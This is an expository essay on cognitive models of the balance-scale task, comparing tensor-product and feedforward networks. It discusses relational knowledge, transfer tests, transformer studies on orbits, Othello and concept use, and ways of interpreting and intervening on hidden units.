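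Here T is the content of a cell, and A, B, D and O are the activations for the left weight, left distance, right distance and outcome. The sum runs over all values of *a*, *b*, *d* and *o*. If there are two weights on the fourth peg on the left, the right weights are on the second peg and the outcome is "balanced", then one activation in each of the four lists is 1 and the rest are 0. All the other terms in the sum are therefore 0, and the activation for each right weight *w* is the content of the cell T(2, 4, *w*, 2, balanced). That cell contains a 1 when *w* is 4 and a 0 otherwise.

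The same 1,875 cells can answer questions in every direction:

| Components supplied | Component retrieved | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 2 at 4, right distance 2, balanced | right weight | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Left 2 at 4, right distance 2, left down | right weight | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Left weight 2, right 4 at 2, balanced | left distance | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Left 2 at 4, right 4 at 2 | outcome (left down, balanced, right down) | (0, 1, 0) | balanced |

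The second row shows that when a question has several answers, the model activates all of them. If no weight fits, all five activations are 0.

Each fact also needs to be stored only once. In the learning process Phillips and colleagues describe, adding the outer product for a pair makes each member retrievable from the other.

Halford and colleagues explain that retrieval is exact with any set of activation lists that, treated as vectors, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The lists therefore don't have to consist of a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Lists that overlap make it possible to confuse similar values, as people do.

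### What omnidirectional access costs

The tensor gives every possible combination of values its own cell to keep track of which values belong together. Recording each value with its role, such as "left weight: 2" and "right weight: 4", and adding these records together would need fewer cells, but it works only for a single problem. Every number from 1 to 5 occurs as a left weight, a right weight, a left distance and a right distance, so after all 625 problems every value would be linked to every role, and the combined record wouldn't show which values belong together. Halford and colleagues make this point with addition facts, and conclude that the network has to either label each fact separately or bind all of its parts at once, as the tensor does.

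The drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. An array built from *k* lists of *n* units each has *n*^*k* cells. For the balance scale, the outcome and one quantity need 15 cells, and each further quantity multiplies this by five, so all four quantities need 1,875. A scale with two stacks on each side would have eight quantities and need 1,171,875 cells. McClelland's network has 54 adjustable numbers and would have 94 with inputs for the extra stacks, though these might not be enough to learn the task.

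Storing more facts about the same variables requires no new cells. Retrieval also remains quick. Halford and colleagues calculate that it takes at most *k* + 2 steps if all the cells work at the same time, or seven steps for the balance scale.

They see this heavy computational demand as an advantage of the model, because it would explain a limit on human thought. They read the experimental evidence as showing that people can handle about four related variables at once, and the balance scale has four. The tensor's computational demand would then explain why the task is hard and why children master it late.

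They found that a network can tolerate losing many of its cells only if it stores few facts relative to the number of cells. In one of their simulations, an array with five axes of 16 units each could still distinguish its stored facts from other combinations after losing up to 93.75% of its cells. But the balance-scale table fills one cell in three, and with one-unit-per-value coding, each filled cell the network loses removes one stored problem.

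### A table without torque

The tensor-product model of the balance scale never multiplies a weight by its distance. It multiplies activations, nearly all of them 0 or 1. Whoever filled the model's 625 cells used the torque rule to choose which ones to fill, and the network only stores the result.

A tensor that stored the addition rule's outcomes, 52 of which are wrong, would also have full omnidirectional access, but to an incorrect relation. The access test therefore can't replace choosing problems on which the addition and multiplication rules give different answers.

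With one-unit-per-value coding, the table also can't generalise to new problems. If it is built without (2, 4, 4, 2, balanced), that cell stays at 0, and asking for the problem's outcome activates nothing. McClelland's network could still answer from what it had learned about each weight and each distance, although neither model has a unit for a sixth weight.

Halford and colleagues do describe a way to do the task using torques, in which a person can multiply weight by distance on each side and then compare the results. Each multiplication involves three variables (weight, distance and torque) and the comparison involves two, so no step involves both weights and both distances at once.

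Tensors could carry out these steps as well. Weights and distances from 1 to 5 produce 14 different torques, so a multiplication table would need 5 × 5 × 14 = 350 cells, and a table for comparing two torques would need 14 × 14 × 3 = 588. To find the missing weight in the worked example:

1. The multiplication table takes two weights and the fourth peg and returns a torque of 8 for the left side.
2. The comparison table takes "balanced" and a left torque of 8 and returns a right torque of 8.
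3. The multiplication table takes a torque of 8 and the second peg and returns four weights.

This arrangement needs 938 cells instead of 1,875. It has omnidirectional access and contains something that corresponds to torque, though it looks up the products in a table instead of calculating them. Something still has to put the steps in the right order, which is different for each kind of question. Halford and colleagues think that a person who plans such a sequence must already represent that the outcome depends on weight and distance on both sides.

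Phillips and colleagues wrote that neither the tensor nor the feedforward network was necessarily the superior model of people at that stage. They noted that the feedforward network reproduces the torque-difference effect. Nothing in the table as described here would produce this effect, since looking up torques of 16 and 15 is no harder than looking up 25 and 1. The table also doesn't progress through Siegler's rules, because each fact is either in it or missing.

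### The other properties of relational knowledge

Omnidirectional access is one item on a longer list. Halford and colleagues applied only this one to McClelland's network, but the network's design makes it possible to check most of the others:

| Property | What it means on the balance scale | Does McClelland's network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence with the world | The combinations it represents are the ones that hold | Largely, since most of its outcomes are right |
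| Distinct roles | A 3 for the left weight differs from a 3 for the right distance | Yes, each role has its own input units |
| Components that keep their identity | The original weights and distances remain recoverable after they have been linked | Only at the input, because hidden units merge them |
| A symbol for the relation | "Left down" is a component that can be supplied as well as retrieved | No, it is only an output |
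| Truth value | It can judge whether a complete combination, such as (2, 4, 4, 2, left down), holds | No, someone else has to compare its answer with the stated outcome |
| Operations on relations | It can select, project and join | No |
| Systematicity | If the left side goes down, swapping the two sides makes the right side go down | Not as an inference, because it learns about each side separately |
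| Higher-order relations | "Moving the weight outwards *caused* the left side to go down" links two facts about the scale | No |
| Modifiability | It can switch to another relation, such as "has more weight", without new learning | No |

The illustrative network described earlier shows how a network can lose the individual values of its components. Its W-left unit has the same activation, 0.731, for three weights against two, two against one, and five against four. Beyond this unit, the network has only the difference between the weights, which is useful for predicting the outcome but not for reporting either weight.

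Changing one of the tensor model's inputs can switch the relation it uses. Halford and colleagues report simulations in which a single array stored both addition and multiplication facts without interference. Given 3 and 2, it returned 5 or 6 depending on which operation's symbol was active. McClelland's network has no input of this kind, so it needs further training to answer a different question about the same scale.

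Several of the entries marked "no" have the same cause as the failure of omnidirectional access. Phillips and colleagues describe this cause as the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. The network's knowledge of how weights and distances determine the outcome is in its connection strengths, which a researcher can analyse from outside but no other part of the network can use as input. These entries are therefore not independent evidence against the network.

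A later review by the same three researchers, *Relational knowledge* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 2010), shortens the list to three core properties: mappings that preserve structure (as when the dots on a map stand in the same relations as the towns), systematicity, and compositionality. Compositionality here means that the parts of a representation keep their identity and remain accessible. The review's example is that someone who knows that a horse is larger than a dog can say what is larger than a dog and also how the two are related. The review therefore keeps the requirement of access in several directions but calls it compositionality.

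The review applies the test to a later network, built by Timothy Rogers and McClelland, that learns facts about plants and animals. Given "robin" and "is a", the network produces "bird", but it can't produce "robin" when given "is a" and "bird". Halford and colleagues attribute this to the asymmetry between its input and output layers, which also prevents the balance-scale network from reporting a missing weight. They still call such networks complementary to models like the tensor model, because the codes that form in the hidden layers could be a basis for relational knowledge.

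## Testing whether what was learned carries over to a related task

McClelland's network needs new units and further training before it can answer a reversed question, such as how many weights would balance the scale. The amount of training it needs is evidence of what it has already learned. If the connections that predict the outcome capture how weight, distance and outcome are related, the network should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the same relation. If they capture only a way of producing "left", "right" or "balance", it should need about as many examples as a network never trained on balance problems.

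### Measuring transfer

Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on later learning "transfer". According to a National Academies chapter, they often measure it as a percentage saving, by comparing how quickly people learn a task with and without first learning a similar one. If an untrained network learns the task from 40 examples and a previously trained one learns it from 10, the saving is 75%. Transfer is negative when earlier learning makes the new task harder.

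Phillips and Halford (1997), in *Systematicity*, apply this idea to the difference between associations and relations. An associative system learns each direction separately, so it needs two steps to link A and B both ways, while a relational system needs only one. Both give the same answers once they have finished learning, so a test must come earlier to distinguish them. After the first step, the associative system can answer in only one direction. Language models can get stuck in this state too. After training on "A is B", a model fails on questions that run from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Phillips and Halford argue that if people never pass through such a state, this supports the view that they store relations, although a system built out of associations could still implement the relations.

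### The same puzzle for people and networks

The evidence about people comes from experiments by Halford, Bain and Maybery. Their puzzle uses four meaningless three-letter strings and two shapes. Each string stands for a corner of a square, and the shapes stand for a horizontal and a vertical move, but the experimenters did not mention the square. For example, a participant sees PEJ and a triangle, predicts the next string, and then learns that the answer is BIP. There are eight such pairs. Each participant worked through four puzzles with different strings and shapes but the same structure.

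On the first pass through the fourth puzzle, 12 participants made an average of 2.00 errors on the eight pairs. Even someone who used the square perfectly would average about 1.17 errors, because they would have to guess on the first pair with each shape, with a one-in-three chance of being right the first time and a one-in-two chance the second. Phillips and Halford calculate an average of 3.34 errors for someone who had noticed only that a string never leads to itself and that no string goes with the same shape twice. The participants did significantly better than that, though not perfectly.

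In a follow-up, participants also had to find the missing shape when given both strings, or the starting string when given the shape and the final string. Phillips (1998), in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, reports that they got six of the eight right in both cases. Finding the missing shape is the better test of relational knowledge, because applying any shape twice returns the original string. If the triangle leads from PEJ to BIP, it also leads from BIP to PEJ, so someone who had learned the puzzle in only one direction could still find the string that comes before BIP.

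Phillips and Halford gave the puzzle to a network with six input units, two hidden layers of three and two units, and four output units. They planned to imitate a new set of strings and shapes by keeping the connections between the two hidden layers and resetting all the others. In preliminary runs, however, the network failed to learn much of the second puzzle, although its old connection strengths would have solved it. They therefore made the test much easier by resetting only the connections from one string's input unit after the network had learned all eight pairs. They then retrained those connections on seven pairs to see whether the network could predict the eighth.

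The network correctly predicted the eighth pair in seven of ten runs when one of the unit's three connections was reset, but did no better than chance when all three were reset. In four of the runs with all three reset, it had learned all seven training pairs and still got the eighth wrong. Phillips and Halford explain that more combinations of connection strengths fit the seven pairs than fit all eight, and nothing in training favours the ones that fit all eight.

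Phillips then worked out how many pairs a network could predict on a new puzzle if its designer added certain features. Each row of the table adds to the features in the row before.

| Feature | Why it helps | Most pairs predicted, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden connections shared between puzzles | They could carry the common structure | 0 |
| Only four possible states in the last hidden layer | Each answer needs just one example | 4 |
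| Two-way connections between strings and hidden states | A string learned as input also works as an answer | 5 |
| Connection changes that enforce one-to-one matching | The last string must belong to the last free corner | 6 |
| Omnidirectional access, as in the tensor-product model | The same knowledge also gives missing shapes and starting strings | 6 in each direction |

Phillips gives people the same score as the last row. But the human figure is an average from an experiment, while the figures from 4 upwards are theoretical maximums that no trained network reached in his study. The zero may also be too low, since according to the abstract of *Systematic minds, unsystematic models* (1999), feedforward networks with shared connections can show some transfer, though less than people do.

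The puzzle also differs from the balance scale in that its strings are arbitrary, whereas weights and distances have an order. Phillips gave each string its own input unit so that the network could not benefit from any similarity between strings, which suits the puzzle. But a network that has learned the order of weights and distances on one task could use it on another, so we can't infer from the low scores for feedforward networks how well a balance-scale network would do.

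### A proposed test for the balance scale

Nobody appears to have published a transfer test on McClelland's network. One possible test is to give the network the left weight and both distances and ask for the right-hand weight that balances the scale. This question has an answer in 49 cases when weights and distances are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

1. Train the network to predict outcomes, as McClelland did, and then freeze the connections into its four hidden units.
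2. Add five output units, one for each possible right weight, and take the most active as the answer.
3. Train only the new connections, leaving the right-weight inputs at 0. Start with five questions, then try ten, 20 and so on, each time testing the network on questions kept out of training.
4. Give the same questions to a fresh network that has to learn all its connections, and compare how many examples each network needs.

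If reusing the hidden units lets a network learn the new task from fewer examples, that would not be enough to show that they encode torque. The units will also have learned the order of the numbers, such as that four weights are more than three, which a fresh network has to learn from the new examples. The addition rule depends on this order too, so a useful control would be a third network, trained on the outcomes that the addition rule gives. If reusing its hidden units reduces the number of examples by just as much, the reduction is probably due to the order. The test questions should also include some of the four that the addition rule gets wrong.

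The illustrative network that adds weight and distance could not pass this test, however many examples it received. When four weights are on the left side's first peg and the unknown weight is on the right side's second peg, the answer is 2. When the four weights are on the third peg and the unknown weight is on the fourth, the answer is 3. The distance units respond only to the difference in distance, which is one peg in both questions, so all four hidden units have the same activations each time and no output connected to them could give both answers.

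### From orbits to forces

In the closest modern experiment, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Newton's law later explained the ellipses, and it also applies to other problems.

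Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. This gave about 20 billion tokens (the units of data the network receives). They used these to train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers.

The transformer's predictions were very accurate on solar systems kept out of training, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the planet's previous position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

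Vafa and colleagues then adapted the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and *r* is the distance between them. They first trained the transformer further on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

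In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on another 1,000. They made the test fairly lenient by revealing the force at two points in each test system and testing only at points that closely resembled the training data. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. The search returned a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

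For comparison, they gave the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities to a simple program they call an oracle. To predict a force, the oracle finds the two most similar cases in its training data and uses their forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The transformer probably doesn't use the strange formulas, since symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of numbers. The evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law either is that its predictions followed no consistent law, while symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions. But the oracle had an easier task, because it was given the masses and velocities directly, while the transformer had to work from positions. The oracle's success shows that this amount of data is enough to learn to predict forces, given the right information.

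Vafa and colleagues also measured the transformer's inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to learn from few examples. They made 100 small training sets in which the correct output was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and adapted a separate copy of the transformer to each. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different physical situations, and different outputs for similar ones. Training a new transformer on simpler systems, with two bodies of similar mass, did not help.

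In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other points were poor. The models date from 2025, and the test covered only five solar systems.

The comparison most like the balance-scale proposal used the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves and then trained them to answer new questions about the board. They compared these networks with others that had to learn the new questions from scratch. The transformers' accuracy was:

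| New question | From scratch | After training on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more pieces along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Earlier training clearly helped. But when Vafa and colleagues measured whether the transformer gave the same output for different lists of moves that lead to the same board, it scored 0.70 with earlier training and 0.71 without, where 1 is perfect. They found a possible explanation when they trained a network to reconstruct the board. The network often put pieces in the wrong places, but its board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict moves. A balance-scale network could similarly learn enough about weight and distance to predict outcomes without learning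 the whole relation, and this could help it with a new task.

### Whether different training leads to Newton's law

The transformer's failure may be partly due to how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and represented each as a separate item, with nothing to indicate which intervals were neighbours. This is much like one-unit-per-value coding on the balance scale. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained transformer and found that it had learned the order of the intervals only roughly. They argue that it could not calculate gravity without an accurate measure of distance.

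Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received positions as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the transformers to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use. They then checked how closely a weighted sum of each transformer's internal activations could match the force on the planet or the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best match.

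| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

A transformer that can use 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, while one that can use only two computes something very close to the force. The transformers that could use more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by its accuracy would mean choosing one that fits an ellipse.

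This shows that training choices matter, but the transformer's success in learning Newton's law was limited. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. A transformer restricted in this way can hardly predict the next position without computing something like the force. The sun's pull also had the same strength in every simulated system, so the transformer did not need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that represents forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation, and they did not adapt their transformers to a new task.

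### Defining a concept and using it

Language models allow another kind of transfer test because they can state a rule as well as apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. A model may correctly answer the questions that would establish understanding in a person, but get other questions about the concept wrong. They call those wrong answers "potemkins", after the fake Potemkin villages.

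The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce its own, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported rate for classification is 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

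The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge what they had produced. On the same scale, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a third test, models wrote and answered new questions on topics where they had already given a correct answer, and then graded their own work. The average failure rate was 0.62 on this scale, which corresponds to 31% of the grades. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes.

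One objection is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even in a person. The researchers responded by also requiring several correct classifications before they counted a concept as understood, but this improved performance on further questions only modestly. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers answered with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not test a comparison group of people. This is a significant gap, since their argument depends on how people's definitions relate to their other answers. The self-grading test also counts every inconsistency as a misunderstanding, when some may be slips. The rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

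### Why a failed transfer is ambiguous

A system may fail to transfer because it has no knowledge of the rule, or because the new training doesn't reach the knowledge it has. The logarithmic network described earlier, which gets all 625 balance problems right, is an example of the second case. In the proposed test, its hidden units W-left and D-left would have these activations:

| Left side | Right peg | Weight needed to balance | W-left | D-left |
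|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weight on peg 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 weights on peg 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 weights on peg 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The activations in the third row are halfway between those in the first two, and the same is true of W-right and D-right. Each new output unit's net input is the sum of the hidden activations multiplied by its connection strengths, so its net input for the third question is also halfway between the other two. If the unit for "5" has the largest net input on the first two questions, it must also have the largest on the third, where the answer should be 4. Training the new connections cannot correct this.

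Yet the hidden units' net inputs contain all the information the task requires. The net input of W-left is the logarithm of the left weight, and the net input of D-left is the logarithm of the ratio of the left distance to the right distance. Their sum is the logarithm of the missing weight. If the new outputs received these net inputs instead of the activations, they could learn to answer all 49 questions. The adding network would still fail, because its net inputs are also identical for questions with different answers.

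Testers can learn more by varying how they adapt a network. Vafa and colleagues did this with Othello, using between 10 and 500 examples and between 10 and 500 training steps. None of these settings made the networks consistently treat identical boards alike and different boards differently. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training setup, but other methods of adaptation might have worked.

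People also often fail to apply what they know to a new kind of problem. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review, concludes that transfer to distant subjects is difficult. A student may know the torque rule well enough to calculate torques on a balance scale and still not think of using it to explain a wrench. For the same reason, the orbit experiment is better evidence that the transformer did not apply Newton's law to a new task than that it contained nothing resembling the law.

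## Examining the network's internal computation

A network can fail a transfer test because the new training doesn't use what the network has already learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the connection strengths and hidden units directly. McClelland's network is small enough to work out by hand which connection strengths would let it compare torques.

### Connection strengths that compare torques

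The logarithmic network described earlier shows that the units and wiring of McClelland's network do not prevent it from mastering the torque rule. The logarithmic network used all four hidden units, but two are enough, one for weight and one for distance. The connection strengths below follow from the activation formula rather than from training.

Call the weights on the two sides wL and wR, and the distances dL and dR. As before, the connection into W-left from the input for *x* weights has a strength of ln *x* on the left and −ln *x* on the right, and the bias is 0. Then:

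activation of W-left = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln wL − ln wR))) = 1 / (1 + wR/wL) = wL / (wL + wR)

This is the left side's share of the total weight. With the same strengths for distance, the activation of D-left is dL / (dL + dR), the left side's share of the total distance. On a balanced scale, the two shares add up to 1. For example, a side with two-thirds of the weight has one-third of the distance. In general:

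wL / (wL + wR) + dL / (dL + dR) − 1 = (wL × dL − wR × dR) / ((wL + wR) × (dL + dR))

The denominator is always positive, so the result is positive if the left torque is greater, negative if the right torque is greater, and 0 if they are equal. The left output has a connection of strength 44 from each of the two hidden units and a bias of −44, so its net input is 44 times this result. The right output has the same strengths and bias with the signs reversed. The connections from the remaining hidden units, W-right and D-right, to both outputs have strength 0.

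McClelland's threshold requires the outputs to differ by more than 0.333, which takes a net input of about 0.692. The smallest result other than 0 is 1/63, for four weights on the fourth peg against three on the fifth. (Torques that differ by 2 or more give at least 2/100, since neither sum in the denominator can exceed 10. Among torques that differ by 1, 16 and 15 give the largest denominator, 7 × 9.) Multiplying 1/63 by 44 gives 0.698, which is just above 0.692, so the network answers all 625 problems correctly.

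| Left side | Right side | W-left | D-left | Sum minus 1 | Outputs (left, right) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 2 | 2 at 5 | 0.600 | 0.286 | −4/35 | 0.01, 0.99 | right side down |
| 5 at 1 | 1 at 4 | 0.833 | 0.200 | 1/30 | 0.81, 0.19 | left side down |
| 4 at 4 | 3 at 5 | 0.571 | 0.444 | 1/63 | 0.668, 0.332 | left side down |
| 2 at 4 | 4 at 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | balance |

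The strengths have to be fairly precise. Torques of 16 and 15 differ by only 0.065 on the logarithmic scale, so small errors in the four strengths involved can hide which torque is greater. McClelland's training did not produce strengths this precise.

The constructed network compares torques, at least in the sense that its outputs depend only on which torque is greater. But it works in only one direction and can't output how many weights would balance the scale. So finding a torque comparison inside a network wouldn't show that the network has omnidirectional access.

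### What one trained network computed

In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task* (2003), Michael Dawson and Corinne Zimmerman trained a network until it solved every problem, then looked inside it for the procedure it used. Earlier modellers had mostly tried to match children's answers. Zimmerman's doctoral thesis, *A Network Interpretation Approach to the Balance Scale Task* (1999), gives a fuller account of the work.

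Their network has as many units of each kind as McClelland's, but every input unit connects to every hidden unit. It represents distance with one unit per peg and weight with a "thermometer" code, in which three weights switch on the first three of five units. The hidden and output units use a bell-shaped activation function instead of the logistic one, so each is most active when its net input is near a preferred value. After 4,120 epochs of training on all 625 problems, every output was within 0.1 of its target.

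No hidden unit dealt with weight alone or distance alone. Since hidden units can only add up their inputs, Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that the units could not be multiplying weight by distance and might be using the addition rule. They calculated each unit's net input for all 625 problems and compared it with the difference between the torques and with the difference between the sums of weight and distance. Ignoring signs, the net inputs of three units had correlations of 0.92 with the torque difference and 0.97 with the difference between the sums. The correlations for the fourth unit were 0.87 and 0.92.

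They concluded that all four units compute the addition rule but each responds to a different range of results. One is active when the left side has a much larger sum, and another when the right side does. When the sums are close, the units' ranges overlap, and the output units can use the combination of activations to make finer distinctions.

The hidden units can't be computing only the difference between the two sides' sums of weight and distance, as the addition rule does. Dawson and Zimmerman write that this rule gives the correct answer to every problem in the training set, but Zimmerman had reported in her thesis that it solves only 573 of the 625, and the network solved all of them. For example, with four weights on the fourth peg on the left and three on the fifth peg on the right, both sums are 8. Both are also 8 with four weights on the fourth peg on each side. If the hidden units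 computed only the difference between the sums, their activations would be identical for these two problems, and the network would have to give the same answer to both. Instead, it correctly answered "left side down" to the first and "balance" to the second.

The correlations can't show which rule the hidden units use, because a unit's net input would correlate more strongly with the addition difference than with the torque difference under either rule. The net input is the sum of four separate contributions, one from each weight and each distance. Across the 625 problems, any such sum's correlation with the torque difference is 0.949 times its correlation with the addition difference. Even a unit that added the logarithms of weight and distance, and so compared torques perfectly, would correlate at 0.97 with addition and only 0.92 with torque, which are the values Dawson and Zimmerman found.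 A unit that used the addition rule exactly would correlate with it at 1.00.

The connection strengths in Zimmerman's thesis also suggest that the network uses logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 covers 43% of the range from 1 to 5, compared with 25% if all steps are equal. The table compares the step from one weight to two with the range from the first peg to the fifth. This comparison assumes that the network gives weight and distance equal influence.

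| Hidden unit | One weight to two | First peg to fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.44 |

These are only a few rounded strengths, and a slightly different scale with shrinking steps would fit them too. But another of Zimmerman's experiments supports the same reading. She left out the 52 problems that addition gets wrong and trained a network with three hidden units on the rest. The difference between the sums can take 17 values, from −8 to 8. The activations of one hidden unit fell into 15 distinct bands, where the three largest differences shared one band and every other difference had its own. A unit that adds should show this pattern. In the network trained on all 625 problems, the activations were spread out instead of falling into bands.

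The 52 problems also made training much longer. Networks with four hidden units needed an average of 4,092 epochs to learn all 625 problems, but only 104 when the 52 were left out. Such a network seems to learn addition quickly, and to learn something close to a comparison of torques if the training list contains enough problems on which addition fails and training continues until the network solves them.

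Dawson and Zimmerman also sorted the 625 problems into groups that produced similar hidden activations. They used seven groups, the smallest number for which all the problems in each group had the same outcome. Three groups contained left-down problems, three contained right-down problems and one contained the balanced ones. The groups within each unbalanced outcome differed by the size of the torque difference, and they cut across Siegler's problem types. The method guaranteed that the groups would match the outcomes, but it didn't guarantee either of these results. From them, the researchers predicted that people's response times would depend on the torque difference and not on Siegler's types, and they report that adults' response times did.

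### Reading a hidden unit and changing it

Dawson and Zimmerman read quantities from the hidden units without changing anything inside the network. Liu and colleagues similarly matched a weighted sum of a transformer's activations to the force on a planet. Such a match shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Two hidden units in the constructed network illustrate this. Suppose the connections into W-right and D-right mirror those into W-left and D-left. W-right's activation is then the right side's share of the weight, so recording it would provide exactly as much information as recording W-left's. But W-right's connections to the outputs have a strength of 0, so it doesn't affect the answer.

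A researcher can discover this with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one problem while giving a hidden unit the activation it had on another. With three weights on the second peg against two on the fifth, the network answers "right side down". On a problem with five weights on the left and one on the right, W-left's activation is 0.833. Copying this value into the first problem changes the answer to "left side down", which is correct for five weights on the second peg against one on the fifth. Copying W-right's activation changes nothing. If the researcher instead holds D-left at 0.5 on every problem, the network answers all 625 as Rule I prescribes, which shows that distance affects its answers only through that unit.

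He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a network's mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials it takes. Their central quantity, *D**, measures how much information each trial gives, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If *D** is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a method that is certain to establish the claim eventually, and that accepts a false claim with probability at most α, needs an average of at least:

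log(1/α) / *D**

If two networks give the same answers with the same probabilities, *D** is 0 for any experiment that observes only their answers. An example from He and colleagues compares two systems, each made of four noisy units. The units feed back into each other in one system and form a one-way chain in the other. At the moment the experimenter reads the answer, both systems produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives those odds after about four trials.

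Recording was enough there because the experimenters knew both candidate systems in advance and could record the units in which they differ. In another of their examples, two units go unrecorded, and the experimenters can learn only the product of the two units' reliabilities, however long they record. They can learn more by setting one of those units to a chosen value just once. Interventions are therefore most useful when part of the mechanism is unrecorded.

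A small number of interventions can easily mislead. Researchers often use a single batch of prompts to estimate how well a small set of components carries some information. In simulations of this practice where the claim being tested was false by half a percentage point, it was accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### One cause behind many answers

Knowing which units affect the answers doesn't by itself settle whether the network knows a rule. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a criterion in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives each of the 20 words a meaning and adds a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so a speaker's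 understanding of the sentences fits both.

Evans argued that the theories nonetheless imply different things about the speaker. Someone tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if, for each name, a single state explains why they understand all ten sentences containing it. They should then gain or lose the ability to understand those sentences together. For example, an injury that removes their knowledge of one name should affect all ten. If they had learned each sentence separately, an injury could remove their understanding of one and spare the others.

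Martin Davies developed this idea in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). In his version, whenever a theory derives several results from the same principle, the speaker's corresponding responses must have a common cause. This condition is weaker than Quine's notion of being guided by a rule, because the speaker need not be able to state the principle, but it is stronger than requiring only that the responses fit the rule.

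The criterion distinguishes a stored table from the constructed network, although both give the same 625 answers on the balance scale. Erasing one entry from the table removes one answer. In the network, suppose the connection from the input for the left side's fourth peg to D-left, the distance counterpart of W-left, is changed from ln 4 to 0. Since ln 1 is 0, the network then treats weights on that peg as if they were on the first. This changes 70 of the 125 answers to problems that use the left side's fourth peg, and none of the other 500. This pattern shows that the 125 answers have a common cause.

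However, the network does not follow the torque rule step by step. Three weights on the fourth peg and four weights on the third both have a torque of 12, so the rule should treat them alike once it has computed the torques. In the constructed network they produce different activations in W-left and in D-left, and no unit's activation corresponds to a torque of 12. If Davies's criterion requires each step of the rule to have its own cause, the network tacitly knows a different rule, which compares shares of weight and distance and always gives the same outcome as the torque rule.

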